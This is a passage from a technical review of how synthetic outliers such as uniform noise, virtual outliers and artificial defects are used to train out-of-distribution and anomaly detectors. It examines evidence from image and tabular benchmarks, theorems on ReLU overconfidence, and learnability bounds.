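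The digit network transferred to the striped patterns in the second row, but these also cover the whole image with random values. When only the central 12 by 12 pixels were noisy, it missed almost all of these images. An MNIST digit is also a small patch of non-blank pixels in the middle of a blank square, so the network had probably learned to detect static across the entire image. It accepted about three quarters of the shrunken photographs as digits.

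Yu and Gao ran this network as a baseline for their own method, which compares an image with its reconstruction and caught every outlier in the table. They also counted an outlier as caught only if the network assigned it to the noise class, and a tuned threshold might have caught more. Hein and colleagues did much better on MNIST with blurred noise and an adversarial search, so the failure is clearest for plain, unstructured noise.

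### What 64 photographs can do

Uniform noise makes sense if anomalies can appear anywhere. If so, a handful of real outliers should be nearly useless, because they could cover only a tiny part of the space. Ruff and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that treats one class as normal and the other classes as anomalies. For ImageNet, they used 30 classes and treated each in turn as normal. They took the training outliers from ImageNet-22K with the ImageNet-1K classes removed, so no class of test anomaly appeared among them.

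They compared two ways of using the outliers. A plain binary classifier splits feature space with a flat boundary, so the region it accepts as normal stretches out without limit on one side. Their hypersphere classifier accepts only a ball around the origin. It gives an input with features $z$ the probability $e^{-\|z\|^2}$ of being normal, which leads to the loss

$$\|z\|^2 \;\text{ for normal inputs},\qquad -\log\!\big(1-e^{-\|z\|^2}\big)\;\text{ for outliers}.$$

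Training moves normal features towards the centre and outliers away from it. The experiments used $\sqrt{\|z\|^2+1}-1$ instead of the squared length because it grows more slowly. Intuitively, the ball seems the better choice, because unfamiliar anomalies could fall anywhere outside it.

With the full set of outliers, the plain classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.7% on ImageNet and the hypersphere classifier 97.3%. The best earlier result was 85.7%, from a method that also used outliers but trained the network to recognise how an image had been rotated or shifted. A classifier trained with only 64 random photographs as outliers beat that result. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers made the plain classifier competitive with the best detectors that used none, and the full set brought it to 96.1%. Even outliers from a single class could be enough, as a network trained to tell automobiles from beavers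 was competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles, although the test contained no beavers.

Some of the advantage over earlier methods may come from careful training. Hendrycks and others had already tried a classifier with a related loss on the same ImageNet test and reported only 56.1%, whereas Ruff and colleagues got 97.5% with that loss. Ruff and colleagues suspect, but are not certain, that the earlier figure was so low because the training did not balance normal images and outliers within each batch. However, careful training cannot explain how a classifier learned so much from 64 images.

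Ruff and colleagues attribute it to structure at several scales. A photograph contains edges, textures, parts and whole objects, so one image gives many examples of what the normal class does not look like. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers with a Gaussian filter, which removes fine detail first. Detection performance on ImageNet fell sharply after even slight blurring, and performance on CIFAR-10 declined similarly with 128 outliers. With enough blurring, the hypersphere classifier outperformed the plain one.

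The result of the blurring experiment has another possible explanation. The experiment blurred the outliers but not the normal photographs, so the network could separate the two by sharpness alone. It would then accept any sharp photograph, including all the test anomalies. Blurring both groups equally would show whether fine detail is informative in itself or whether the outliers only need to match the normal images in sharpness. Either explanation counts against simple noise, which lacks both the structure and the low-level statistics of a photograph.

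The benchmark's test anomalies are all photographs of objects from the same database as the normal class and the training outliers. Photographs of any kind occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, so these anomalies are extremely concentrated. The case for uniform noise assumes that anomalies are not concentrated, and that assumption fails badly here. 64 samples from the right region are more useful than any practical amount of noise spread over the whole space.

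On MNIST, by contrast, the hypersphere classifier beat the plain one regardless of how many classes of handwritten letters served as outliers or how much Ruff and colleagues blurred them. They suggest that simple images of digits lack structure at several scales, so each outlier is less informative and the detector has to enclose the normal class tightly. The older intuition that a detector should learn a compact region around normal data therefore still holds for simple images. This supports the aim of the level-set approach, though the outliers in this test were real letters rather than noise.

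### Tables of measurements

Uniform noise has worked best on data with few features. Sipple's example is a thermostat that reports the room temperature and the temperature it is meant to maintain. Each value may be normal on its own while the combination shows that the heating has failed. Uniform noise covers such combinations without anyone having to anticipate them, because it draws each feature independently.

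Sipple trained classifiers on noise for six datasets. The table gives AUROCs for the neural network and for the best of four other detectors: the one-class support vector machine, Deep SVDD, the isolation forest and a later version of it.

| Dataset | Features | Best of four other detectors | Network trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcross | 4 | 90% | 99% |
| Mammography | 6 | 86% | 84% |
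| Building climate control | 7 | 80% | 93% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 96% | 96% |
| Forest cover | 10 | 93% | 86% |
| Satellite | 36 | 71% | 73% |

The large gain on building data fits the thermostat example, since the labelled anomalies there are rooms outside their intended temperature range. Sipple tuned every method on its AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies, so a user without any might do worse. But the method also worked in a pilot system that monitored more than 15,000 devices, each reporting 4 to 20 values, in 145 Californian office buildings. Over 44% of the device-level anomalies it found led to a call for a technician.

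Noise can be useful in training without resembling the real outliers. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) used 19 tabular datasets with labelled outliers. They trained a classifier on the labelled data, then replaced the outliers in the training data with synthetic ones and measured how much worse it did on real outliers. When they fitted a distribution to the real outliers, a mixture of Gaussians reduced the classifier's performance only slightly, while a uniform distribution was a noticeably poor fit.

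Steinbuss and Böhm also made outliers from the normal data alone, as a user without real outliers would have to. They drew one kind uniformly from a slightly enlarged range and another from Gaussian clusters with their covariance multiplied by five. A third kind kept realistic values for each feature but removed the dependence between features. All three reduced performance considerably, though the uniform outliers did so least. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that the uniform noise produced a well-calibrated detector of low-density regions, as the theory of Steinwart and colleagues predicts. Such a detector may find many real outliers even though most of the noise looks nothing like them.

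One of Steinbuss and Böhm's datasets should be hard for uniform noise, because its outliers are diseased trees whose satellite measurements lie close to one another and to those of normal land cover. Malignant tumours in another dataset are spread out and mostly far from the benign ones, which suits uniform noise much better. Steinbuss and Böhm left out two datasets with 53 and 166 features to save computing time, so their results provide little evidence about higher dimensions.

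Lau and colleagues provide the best evidence that a large number of features does not by itself make noise useless. Across the methods they tested, uniform noise brought the most improvements on MVTec, which had the most features of their datasets (1,024 per image). For defective cables, it raised the plain classifier's AUPR from 0.795 to 0.868. They suggest that the known anomalies in MVTec were too sparse and that noise strengthened the anomaly signal. However, the features came from a pretrained network, and the classifier also trained on real defects.

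### Measuring how far synthetic defects miss

Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch directly in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, using 3,085 photographs of reusable transport containers, 1,156 of them defective. They made artificial defects by generating a random pattern, thresholding it into irregular patches, and blending a texture into the photograph within those patches. They then extracted features from each image with a pretrained network and trained a linear classifier to separate intact containers from defective ones.

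Let $d_{\text{real}}$ be the average change in the features caused by a real defect, and $d_{\text{syn}}$ the average change caused by an artificial one. The angle between them is

$$\theta=\arccos\frac{d_{\text{syn}}\cdot d_{\text{real}}}{\|d_{\text{syn}}\|\,\|d_{\text{real}}\|}.$$

An angle of 0 degrees means both kinds of defect change the features in the same way, and 90 degrees means the changes are unrelated. The MVTec products served as a comparison.

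| Images | Angle between artificial and real defects | AUROC, artificial defects only | AUROC, 10% of the real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec textures | 42° | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| MVTec objects | 65° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Transport containers | 73° | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, so less than a third of the average artificial change points in the direction of the real one. The average directions of two halves of the real container defects differed by only 23 degrees. In the table, detection is worse where the angle is larger, but three groups are too few to establish that the angle is the cause. An average direction also ignores how much individual defects vary.

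Changing the random pattern did not solve the problem. The linear classifier scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with ten kinds of pattern, from plain Gaussian noise to checkerboards. But three other methods reached 0.87 to 0.90 without any real defects, using Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. DRAEM blends textures into noise-shaped patches of the image, SuperSimpleNet adds Gaussian noise to the features within such patches, and DSR replaces the feature codes within them. The linear classifier scored 0.65 with DRAEM's patches.

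Wahyudi and colleagues conclude that for these methods the artificial defects apparently only need to differ from intact samples. The methods differ from the linear classifier in much more than their use of noise, so the comparison does not isolate the reason. It does show that a detector can work well with outliers in the wrong place if the method does not treat them as accurate examples of real defects. When Wahyudi and colleagues made the patches more realistic by matching them to the size of real defects, SuperSimpleNet's score fell to 0.42 because the patches had become too small for it.

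### Inputs that no photograph resembles

Noise can also be defended as a way to represent inputs that look nothing like photographs. A faulty camera or a corrupted file can produce such inputs, and a collection of photographs contains few examples of them. The PixelCNN++ results give this argument some support. After exposure to photographs, the model detected Gaussian noise perfectly but scored only 56.5%, barely better than chance, on images made of random extreme pixel values.

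Classifiers seem less vulnerable. The house-number classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues detected both Gaussian noise and random two-valued pixels perfectly after exposure to photographs alone. But when they gave more weight to the hardest outliers, detection improved on the hardest anomalies and became slightly worse on noise. Collections chosen for their closeness to normal data may therefore cover distant outliers poorly. Adding some noise images takes almost no effort and could fix this, although one kind of noise does not guarantee protection against another, as the digit network's 3% on partly noisy images shows.

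## Whether the network's architecture decides what it can learn from synthetic outliers

Uniform or Gaussian noise gives every network the same outliers, but different networks fail on different inputs. Some failures follow from the mathematics of the network's units, and training on noise can delay but not remove them. Others depend on which differences between inputs the network's layers discard.

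### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network assigns some class a probability close to 1 if the input moves far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

1. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, giving zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is linear, with logits $f(x)=Vx+a$.
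2. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions have flat sides and are convex, which means that the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.
3. Now follow a ray $\alpha x$ outwards by increasing $\alpha$. Convexity prevents the ray from leaving a region and coming back. With finitely many regions, it must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
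4. In that last region every logit is a straight line in $\alpha$, with slope $v_k^\top x$ for class $k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The class $m$ with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
5. Its probability therefore tends to 1:

$$p_m(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}e^{\alpha (v_k-v_m)^\top x+a_k-a_m}}\;\to\;1.$$

The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical weights, and an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate this assumption. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, but not vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

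In a simple example with one feature and two classes, the logits are $x$ for class B and $-x$ for class A, and all the training data lie between −1 and 1. The probability of B is 0.88 at $x=1$, 0.998 at $x=3$ and 0.99995 at $x=5$. Training on noise between 2 and 10 can make the logits equal throughout that range. But each bend in the gap between the logits needs a ReLU unit, and the network has finitely many, so the gap is a straight line after the last bend. If it grows by only 0.1 per unit beyond 10, confidence is 0.73 at $x=20$ and 0.99 at $x=56$. Confidence eventually approaches 1 unless the slope is exactly zero, which noise that stops at 10 does not enforce.

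A reject option could help, although Hein and colleagues claim it would not. Their theorem shows only that some output dominates far from the data, and that output can be a background class. In the example, a background logit of $2|x|-5$ is lower than the correct class's logit near the data and higher than every other logit when $|x| > 5$, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly. The energy score can also avoid the problem, because the gap between the largest logit and the others can grow while all of them fall. The architecture rules out low softmax confidence far from the data, but not other ways of flagging an input.

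### The rescaling test

Hein and colleagues tested whether noise training changes this behaviour in practice by comparing ordinary training with ACET, their noise training with an adversarial search. They multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. Most of the rescaled images had pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so in a second test they clipped the images to that range and counted how many still received a confidence above 95%.

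| Classifier | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

ACET delayed overconfidence on three of the four datasets but did not prevent it on any. For CIFAR-100, the median factor required to produce overconfidence did not change, although Hein and colleagues describe the required factors as significantly higher in general.

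The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires scaling an input without limit and pixel values are bounded. The test that clips the scaled values to the valid range is more relevant to photographs. A factor of 8.1 pushes 88% of the values above 1, so clipping produces a mostly white image with darker specks. Such images are valid inputs, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier nearly always classified them with high confidence. At the factor of 49.8 needed for the house-number classifier after ACET, about 98% of the values become 1, and the classifier still gave high-confidence predictions for half of these almost white images. ACET had trained it on soft blotches that used the full range of brightness. A designer choosing noise in advance would have had little reason to add nearly white images, and only a test on the network itself revealed the gap.

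None of this explains why a detector mistakes a moose for a car, since a photograph of a moose lies well inside the box. The theorem matters more in practice for tables of measurements, where a faulty sensor or an unusual network connection can produce a value thousands of times larger than any in training.

### Networks with a built-in guarantee

Radial-basis networks behave in the opposite way. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training points $x_l$. Far from all of these points, every logit approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. With two classes, $\gamma=1$ and a total difference of 10 between the classes' weights, each probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51 once the input is 2.5 away from every training point. They called achieving something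 similar with neural networks a very important open problem.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, did so by attaching two density estimates to a ReLU classifier, one for normal data ($h_1$) and one for outliers ($h_2$). The output for class $y$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,h_1(x)+\frac{\lambda}{K}\,h_2(x)}{h_1(x)+\lambda\,h_2(x)}.$$

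An ideal network trained by outlier exposure would learn the same formula, but this architecture builds it in. Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. Every Gaussian for the outliers must be wider than every Gaussian for normal data, so that the outlier density is always larger far from the training data.

Suppose each mixture is a single Gaussian on a line, centred at 0, with standard deviation 1 for normal data and 2 for outliers. The ratio $h_1/h_2$ is 2 at the centre, 0.45 at $x=2$ and 0.005 at $x=4$. With $\lambda=1$ and two classes, even a ReLU classifier that is completely sure of itself ends up with a confidence of 0.83, 0.65 and 0.50 at these points. The guarantee comes from the widths and holds however poor the training outliers are. (Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, and mention uniform noise as an alternative.)

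They also calculated a ball around each noise image within which their network's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times that of a uniform guess. They then searched those balls for images that would fool other detectors, and every one of those detectors failed on at least one dataset.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, concede that Gaussian mixtures are too crude to give guarantees close to complicated images. Their later method, ProoD, replaces the mixture densities with a second network that estimates the probability $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ that an input is normal. The last layer of this network has only negative weights, and its inputs are never negative because they come from a ReLU. The logit can therefore only fall as those inputs grow. For example, if the logit is $3-0.5a$ for a single activation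 $a$, raising $a$ from 2 to 20 lowers the estimated probability from 0.88 to 0.0009.

ProoD also gives a guarantee around individual outliers. For a box of small changes to an image, it computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer, which gives an upper limit on $p(\text{in}\mid x)$. If that limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the classifier's confidence cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, whatever its network computes. An earlier method applied such bounds to the classifier itself and reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the bounds become too loose in deep networks. ProoD keeps the classifier separate from the network it bounds and loses almost no accuracy.

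Ordinary training could remove this guarantee, however, so Meinke and colleagues keep the second network fixed while the classifier trains and set that network's offset by hand. If training could adjust the offset, it would raise $p(\text{in}\mid x)$, because that increases confidence on normal images, and the result would be an ordinary exposed classifier with no guarantee. The architecture can therefore determine the classifier's behavior at infinity and within a small box around a given outlier. Elsewhere, the second network depends on its training examples as much as any other detector does.

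### Changes that a layer discards

A layer with more inputs than outputs must lose information. In the simplest case, a unit adds two inputs, so (3, 5) and (103, −95) both give 8. The change (100, −100) belongs to the layer's null space, the set of changes $z$ for which $Wz=0$. For any such $z$,

$$W(x+z)=Wx+Wz=Wx,$$

and no score computed from later layers can tell the two inputs apart. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that $z$ may be as large as one likes. They show an image covered in noise that a network cannot distinguish from the clean original.

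The equation is exact for one linear layer. Cook and colleagues extend it to deep networks by adding the separate effects of $x$ and $z$, but these effects generally don't add after a ReLU. A correct version uses the network's linear regions, within each of which the network computes $Vx+a$. With ten classes, $V$ has ten rows. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so at least 3,062 independent directions leave all ten logits unchanged until the image crosses into another region.

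Cook and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that measures how much of each layer's input the layer uses, and flags inputs for which this share is low. Their printed training loss would lower this share for normal data, so one of the two signs is presumably wrong. The detector did worse than a nearest-neighbour detector and two related methods when five CIFAR-10 classes were used as normal data and the other five as outliers. The features came from a network trained on all ten classes, so that network had already seen the outlier classes.

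Features may still contain information that doesn't affect the logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) divides the features of a fine-tuned vision transformer into a part that determines the logits and a large remainder left over from pretraining. For outliers, the remainder often dominates. If the part that determines the logits has length 3 and the remainder grows from 4 to 12, the feature vector grows from 5 to 12.4 while the logits stay the same. A score based on distance or length can detect that change, but the energy score can't because it depends only on the logits.

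This affects the choice of training outliers, because an outlier added after the early layers, unlike one that enters as an image, can't train those layers to stop discarding a useful difference.

### Ten kinds of noise in one network

Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, directly examined how trained networks respond to noise. They trained autoencoders on MNIST digits with two random seeds, varying only the size of the latent layer, the narrow middle layer through which every image must pass. They report nineteen networks, although the sizes they list, from 2 to 19, make eighteen.

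They then fed each network 70,000 noise images from each of ten distributions, including uniform noise, a truncated Gaussian, random black and white pixels in several proportions, and three skewed or two-peaked distributions.

With a small latent layer, the networks reconstructed noise as digits, but one kind of noise could produce several different digits, and the set of digits changed with the seed. With a larger latent layer, a network reconstructed all the noise as nearly the same shape, which resembled a written character but was not a digit. A different seed or latent size gave a different shape.

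The effect of brightness did stay consistent. Agarwala and colleagues measured how strongly each network stretches or shrinks small changes around an input. For large enough latent layers, the ten distributions fell into three groups, with mean brightness below, at, or above 0.5. Uniform noise and random black and white pixels in equal numbers fell into the same group, even though they look very different and have very different statistics.

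A designer who mixes ten kinds of noise for variety may therefore be giving the network only three kinds it can distinguish. The study used only two seeds and small networks trained on digits without any outliers, and training on noise might well teach a network to separate the kinds. Even so, the study is a good reason to measure the variety of training outliers in the network's internal representations rather than in pixels.

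### The shape of the features

Methods that sample in feature space use the network's own features, but most of them assume something about how those features are distributed. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the individual activations of four ImageNet classifiers. In ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, normal images and outliers both gave roughly Gaussian activations, with different variances. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, normal activations looked like the positive half of a Gaussian, while outlier activations had the heavier tail of a Laplace distribution. In MobileNet-V2, a smaller convolutional network, both looked Laplacian, and in ViT-L-16 both looked Gaussian with a large excess of zeros.

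These differences strongly affect detectors that alter activations before computing the score. VRA-P sets small activations to zero and caps large ones, while ASH-S removes small activations and rescales the rest. Mondal and colleagues' own method, PLF, applies a piecewise linear function with three pieces. The table gives the average AUROC over eight sets of outliers.

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-V2 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 |
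|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| Energy | 81.0% | 82.8% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| VRA-P | 88.6% | 86.8% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
| ASH-S | 90.3% | 88.2% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| PLF | 89.4% | 87.5% | 81.1% | 83.9% |

ASH-S is the best of the five methods on ResNet-50, but on the transformers it ranks the images in nearly the reverse of the correct order. PLF works on all four networks even though its tuning used only Gaussian noise images as outliers, which is some support for simple distributions. The tuning used the same noise for every network but fitted the function to each network's activations, and the fitted functions also worked on real photographs.

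*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) seems to contradict this. It compared ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50 on eight sets of outliers, found consistent results, and concluded that networks trained on the same data learn feature spaces with similar properties. However, the scores it gives as examples are the maximum softmax probability and a nearest-neighbour distance. In Mondal and colleagues' results, the maximum softmax probability is also nearly the same for the two networks, so the studies agree where they overlap. The differences between networks appear in scores that depend on the detailed shape of the activations.

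Architecture alone does not determine the shape of a network's feature distribution either. Müller and Hein found that the features of DeiT3, a vision transformer, have much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while a network with the same architecture but a different training recipe roughly fits the Gaussian assumption. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports heavy-tailed residuals within classes for ResNet-50, two other convolutional networks, and Swin-B, a transformer. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, most classes were close to Gaussian, but 24% had two peaks, a bad fit for any method that gives each class a single cluster. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training and finds that the distribution of activations changes with the recipe. Someone who wants to know whether Gaussian outliers suit a network therefore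 has to examine that particular network, not just its architecture.

### Virtual outliers that no image produces

For networks that compute their features with a ReLU, the Gaussian assumption fails in an obvious way, because the features are never negative. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within a class. A Gaussian with these values is negative 21% of the time. With 512 independent features, a draw has about 108 negative coordinates on average, and the chance that it has none is

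$$0.788^{512}\approx10^{-53}.$$

Real features are correlated, which raises the chance that a draw has no negative coordinate. But even if they varied in only 50 independent ways, only about 7 draws in a million would have none. Almost every virtual outlier would then be a point that no image can produce. In their standard forms, all four networks that Du and colleagues used to test VOS compute their features with a ReLU. Vision transformers usually do not, so this objection usually does not apply to them.

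A second limit is that the virtual outliers in VOS directly train only the last layer and the small network that takes the energy as input. VOS draws these outliers from stored feature vectors, which are constants by that stage, so the outlier half of its loss has zero gradient with respect to all earlier weights. The other half of the loss does train the earlier layers, but it uses only normal images. If the network maps dogs to the same features as cats, no virtual outlier directly trains it to separate them.

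The last layer also receives little information that would separate virtual outliers from normal objects. The PASCAL-VOC detector turns 1,024 features into 20 class logits, so at least 1,004 directions in feature space have no effect on the energy. Virtual outliers deviate from the class mean by only about 8% more than ordinary feature vectors, both in the directions that affect the energy and in those that don't. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the energies of virtual outliers and normal objects would overlap almost completely.

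Energy also has the wrong shape for enclosing a class when the logits are linear in the features. It is then concave, so its value at the midpoint between two points is at least the average of its values at those points. If two virtual outliers lie on opposite sides of a class mean, at least one of them has an energy no higher than the mean's, whatever the weights of the last layer. The small extra network in VOS can get around this by learning to treat very low energies as signs of an outlier too.

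### Whether an outlier has to be realistic

Defenders of virtual outliers can reply that these points can regularise a network even if no input could produce them. A linear layer applies the same weights everywhere, so training it on an unreachable point also changes its output at reachable ones. The results partly support this reply, since VOS improved detection on ReLU networks even though the calculation suggests that nearly all its outliers were unreachable.

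Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with two architectures are useful here, because they include outliers from a GAN, which enter as complete images and can train every layer. These are the average AUROCs over six sets of outliers:

| Method | WideResNet-40 | DenseNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 91.88% | 94.51% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers | 93.27% | 87.12% |
| GAN images | 89.60% | 54.14% |
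| VOS | 94.06% | 95.33% |

The GAN images reduced performance on both networks, severely on DenseNet, while the virtual outliers improved it on both. Access to every layer doesn't help if the outliers are bad, and it may let them do more damage. How well a Gaussian fits the features may still matter, since VOS gained 2.2 points on the network where the Mahalanobis distance worked well and 0.8 on the one where it did not. With only two networks, this difference could easily be chance.

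Du and colleagues also tested VOS on RegNetX, a newer convolutional network, and reached an AUROC of 89.08% on driving scenes with COCO images as the test outliers, compared with 86.87% for ResNet-50. They did not run RegNetX without synthetic outliers, so the improvement may be due to the network alone. None of the four architectures is a transformer.

Virtual outliers train only the final layers. If this were a serious handicap, sampling them one layer earlier should help. When Du and colleagues tried this, AUROC fell slightly, from 88.70% to 88.24% on PASCAL-VOC and from 86.87% to 86.08% on driving scenes. They explain that deeper features separate the classes better. However, these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and one extra layer is a small step towards training the whole network, so the experiment does not settle whether the handicap is serious.

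The other experiment replaced the logistic loss with a margin loss that acts directly on the energy. On PASCAL-VOC the AUROC was 87.90%, compared with 88.70% for the full method and 83.69% for the energy score without outliers. On driving scenes the corresponding figures were 83.47%, 86.87% and 77.48%. Most of the benefit therefore remained without the extra network that could correct for the shape of the energy. Since a linear last layer alone cannot enclose the classes, much of the improvement probably comes from elsewhere, perhaps from the half of the loss that trains the earlier layers to give normal objects low energy. Freezing those layers while the outlier loss is active would test this, but Du and colleagues do not report such a run.

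## Whether exposure to one kind of outlier teaches detection of other kinds

No set of training outliers includes every kind, so a detector has to apply what it learned from some kinds to others. Training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers taught a house-number classifier to detect emojis, but the digit network that learned to detect static missed images with static only in the middle. For theoretical reasons, no method can guarantee such transfer in general, and experiments suggest that several properties of the training outliers affect it.

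### When detection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask how well a detector is guaranteed to perform if it is trained only on normal data. They consider a set of possible pairs of distributions, one for normal data and one for outliers. Detection is learnable if some algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for each pair, and the same amount of data is enough for every pair.

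Detection is not learnable over the set of all possible worlds, because normal data and outliers can overlap. Suppose the two distributions are identical and a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs are outliers. The best rule accepts everything when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and rejects everything when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and its error is 0.1 in both cases. A learner that sees only normal data has no information about $\alpha$. If it always accepts, its error is 0.9 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

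Detection can still fail when outliers and normal data don't overlap, because outliers may lie in the gaps between any finite number of normal examples. Fang and colleagues proved that a fully connected network can learn detection in all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital images meet this condition, since 3,072 values with 256 levels each allow about $10^{7398}$ different images, but a guarantee that depends on so large a number has no practical value. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. Both versions conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

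*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions of normal data and outliers. Requiring that the two don't overlap is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but requiring a gap between them is. If outliers always lie more than a distance $\tau$ from the region of normal data, a detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer normal inputs as the training data grow.

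The amount of data needed can still be enormous. If normal data span ten times the gap in each feature, five well-placed examples are enough to cover them when there is one feature, but billions are needed when there are ten. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed partly because the usual benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear gap.

None of these learners trains on outliers. Outlier exposure adds information only about the outliers in its training collection. The same normal data and training outliers can occur with different test outliers, so the training data alone can't determine which outliers will appear at test time. Any guarantee of detecting them therefore requires an assumption about how they relate to the training outliers.

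### A bound based on distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make that connection by measuring how far apart the two distributions are. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the average loss on normal data, $R_{\text{aux}}$ the average outlier loss on the training outliers, and $R_{\text{test}}$ the same loss on the outliers met in use. For the trained network $\hat w$ they prove that, with high probability and under some technical assumptions,

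$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat w)+\lambda R_{\text{test}}(\hat w)\;\le\;\min_w\big[R_{\text{in}}(w)+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}(w)\big]+\lambda L\,W(D_{\text{test}},D_{\text{aux}})+O\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+O\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

The minimum is the best that any network of the chosen kind could do on normal data and training outliers. The last two terms shrink as the numbers of normal examples, $n$, and training outliers, $m$, grow. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move for their distribution to match that of the test outliers. $L$ is the maximum rate at which the outlier loss can change with distance.

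Suppose there are two classes and one feature. The training outliers are spread evenly between 3 and 5, and the test outliers between 6 and 8. Each training point has to move by 3 to match the test distribution, so $W=3$. With $L=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, the distance term is 0.6. Even if the network is perfect on its training data, the bound allows a loss of 0.6 on the test outliers, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.92 in one of the two classes.

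In practice nobody can compute the distance term. Measuring $W$ requires a sample of the outliers met in use, and anyone who had one could train on it instead. $L$ is hard to determine for a deep network, and guaranteed upper bounds on it tend to be too high to be useful. The term also depends on whether one measures distance between pixels or features, and features change during training.

Distance is also an incomplete guide to difficulty. If the normal data in the example lie near 0, test outliers between 1 and 3 are closer to the training outliers ($W=2$) than those between 6 and 8, but they are probably much harder to detect. The bound limits how badly transfer can go, but it doesn't imply that transfer to distant outliers will fail, and with the house-number classifier it did not fail.

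Wang and colleagues' method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains on the worst-case outlier distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training outliers. This replaces $W$ in the bound with $\max(W-\rho,0)$, but it increases the first term because the network must do well on every distribution within that distance. In the example, a radius of 3 removes the distance term, but some of these distributions then include outliers between 0 and 2, where the network should be confident about normal data.

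Searching over distributions is impractical, so DAL searches around individual outliers. For an outlier with features $z$, it takes ten steps towards the shift $p$ that maximises

$$L_{\text{out}}(z+p)-\gamma\|p\|_1,$$

and adjusts the penalty $\gamma$ to keep the average shift near $\rho$. The network then trains on the shifted features. They still depend on a real image, so unlike the virtual outliers in VOS they can train every layer.

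With 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers, DAL accepted fewer test outliers on average than plain outlier exposure did. The share fell from 4.67% to 2.68% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.14% to 29.68% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain was very uneven. Acceptance fell from 46.73% to 19.35% for house numbers but only from 54.30% to 49.35% for Places365 scenes, and it hardly changed for LSUN scenes. The theory motivates the method, but the evidence that it transfers has to come from these tests, because Wang and colleagues chose the radius $\rho$ on held-out data rather than by estimating $W$, and so it does not reflect a known distance to real outliers.

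### How varied the outliers have to be

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured detection by AUPR, which is about 17% for random guessing in their tests.

| CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

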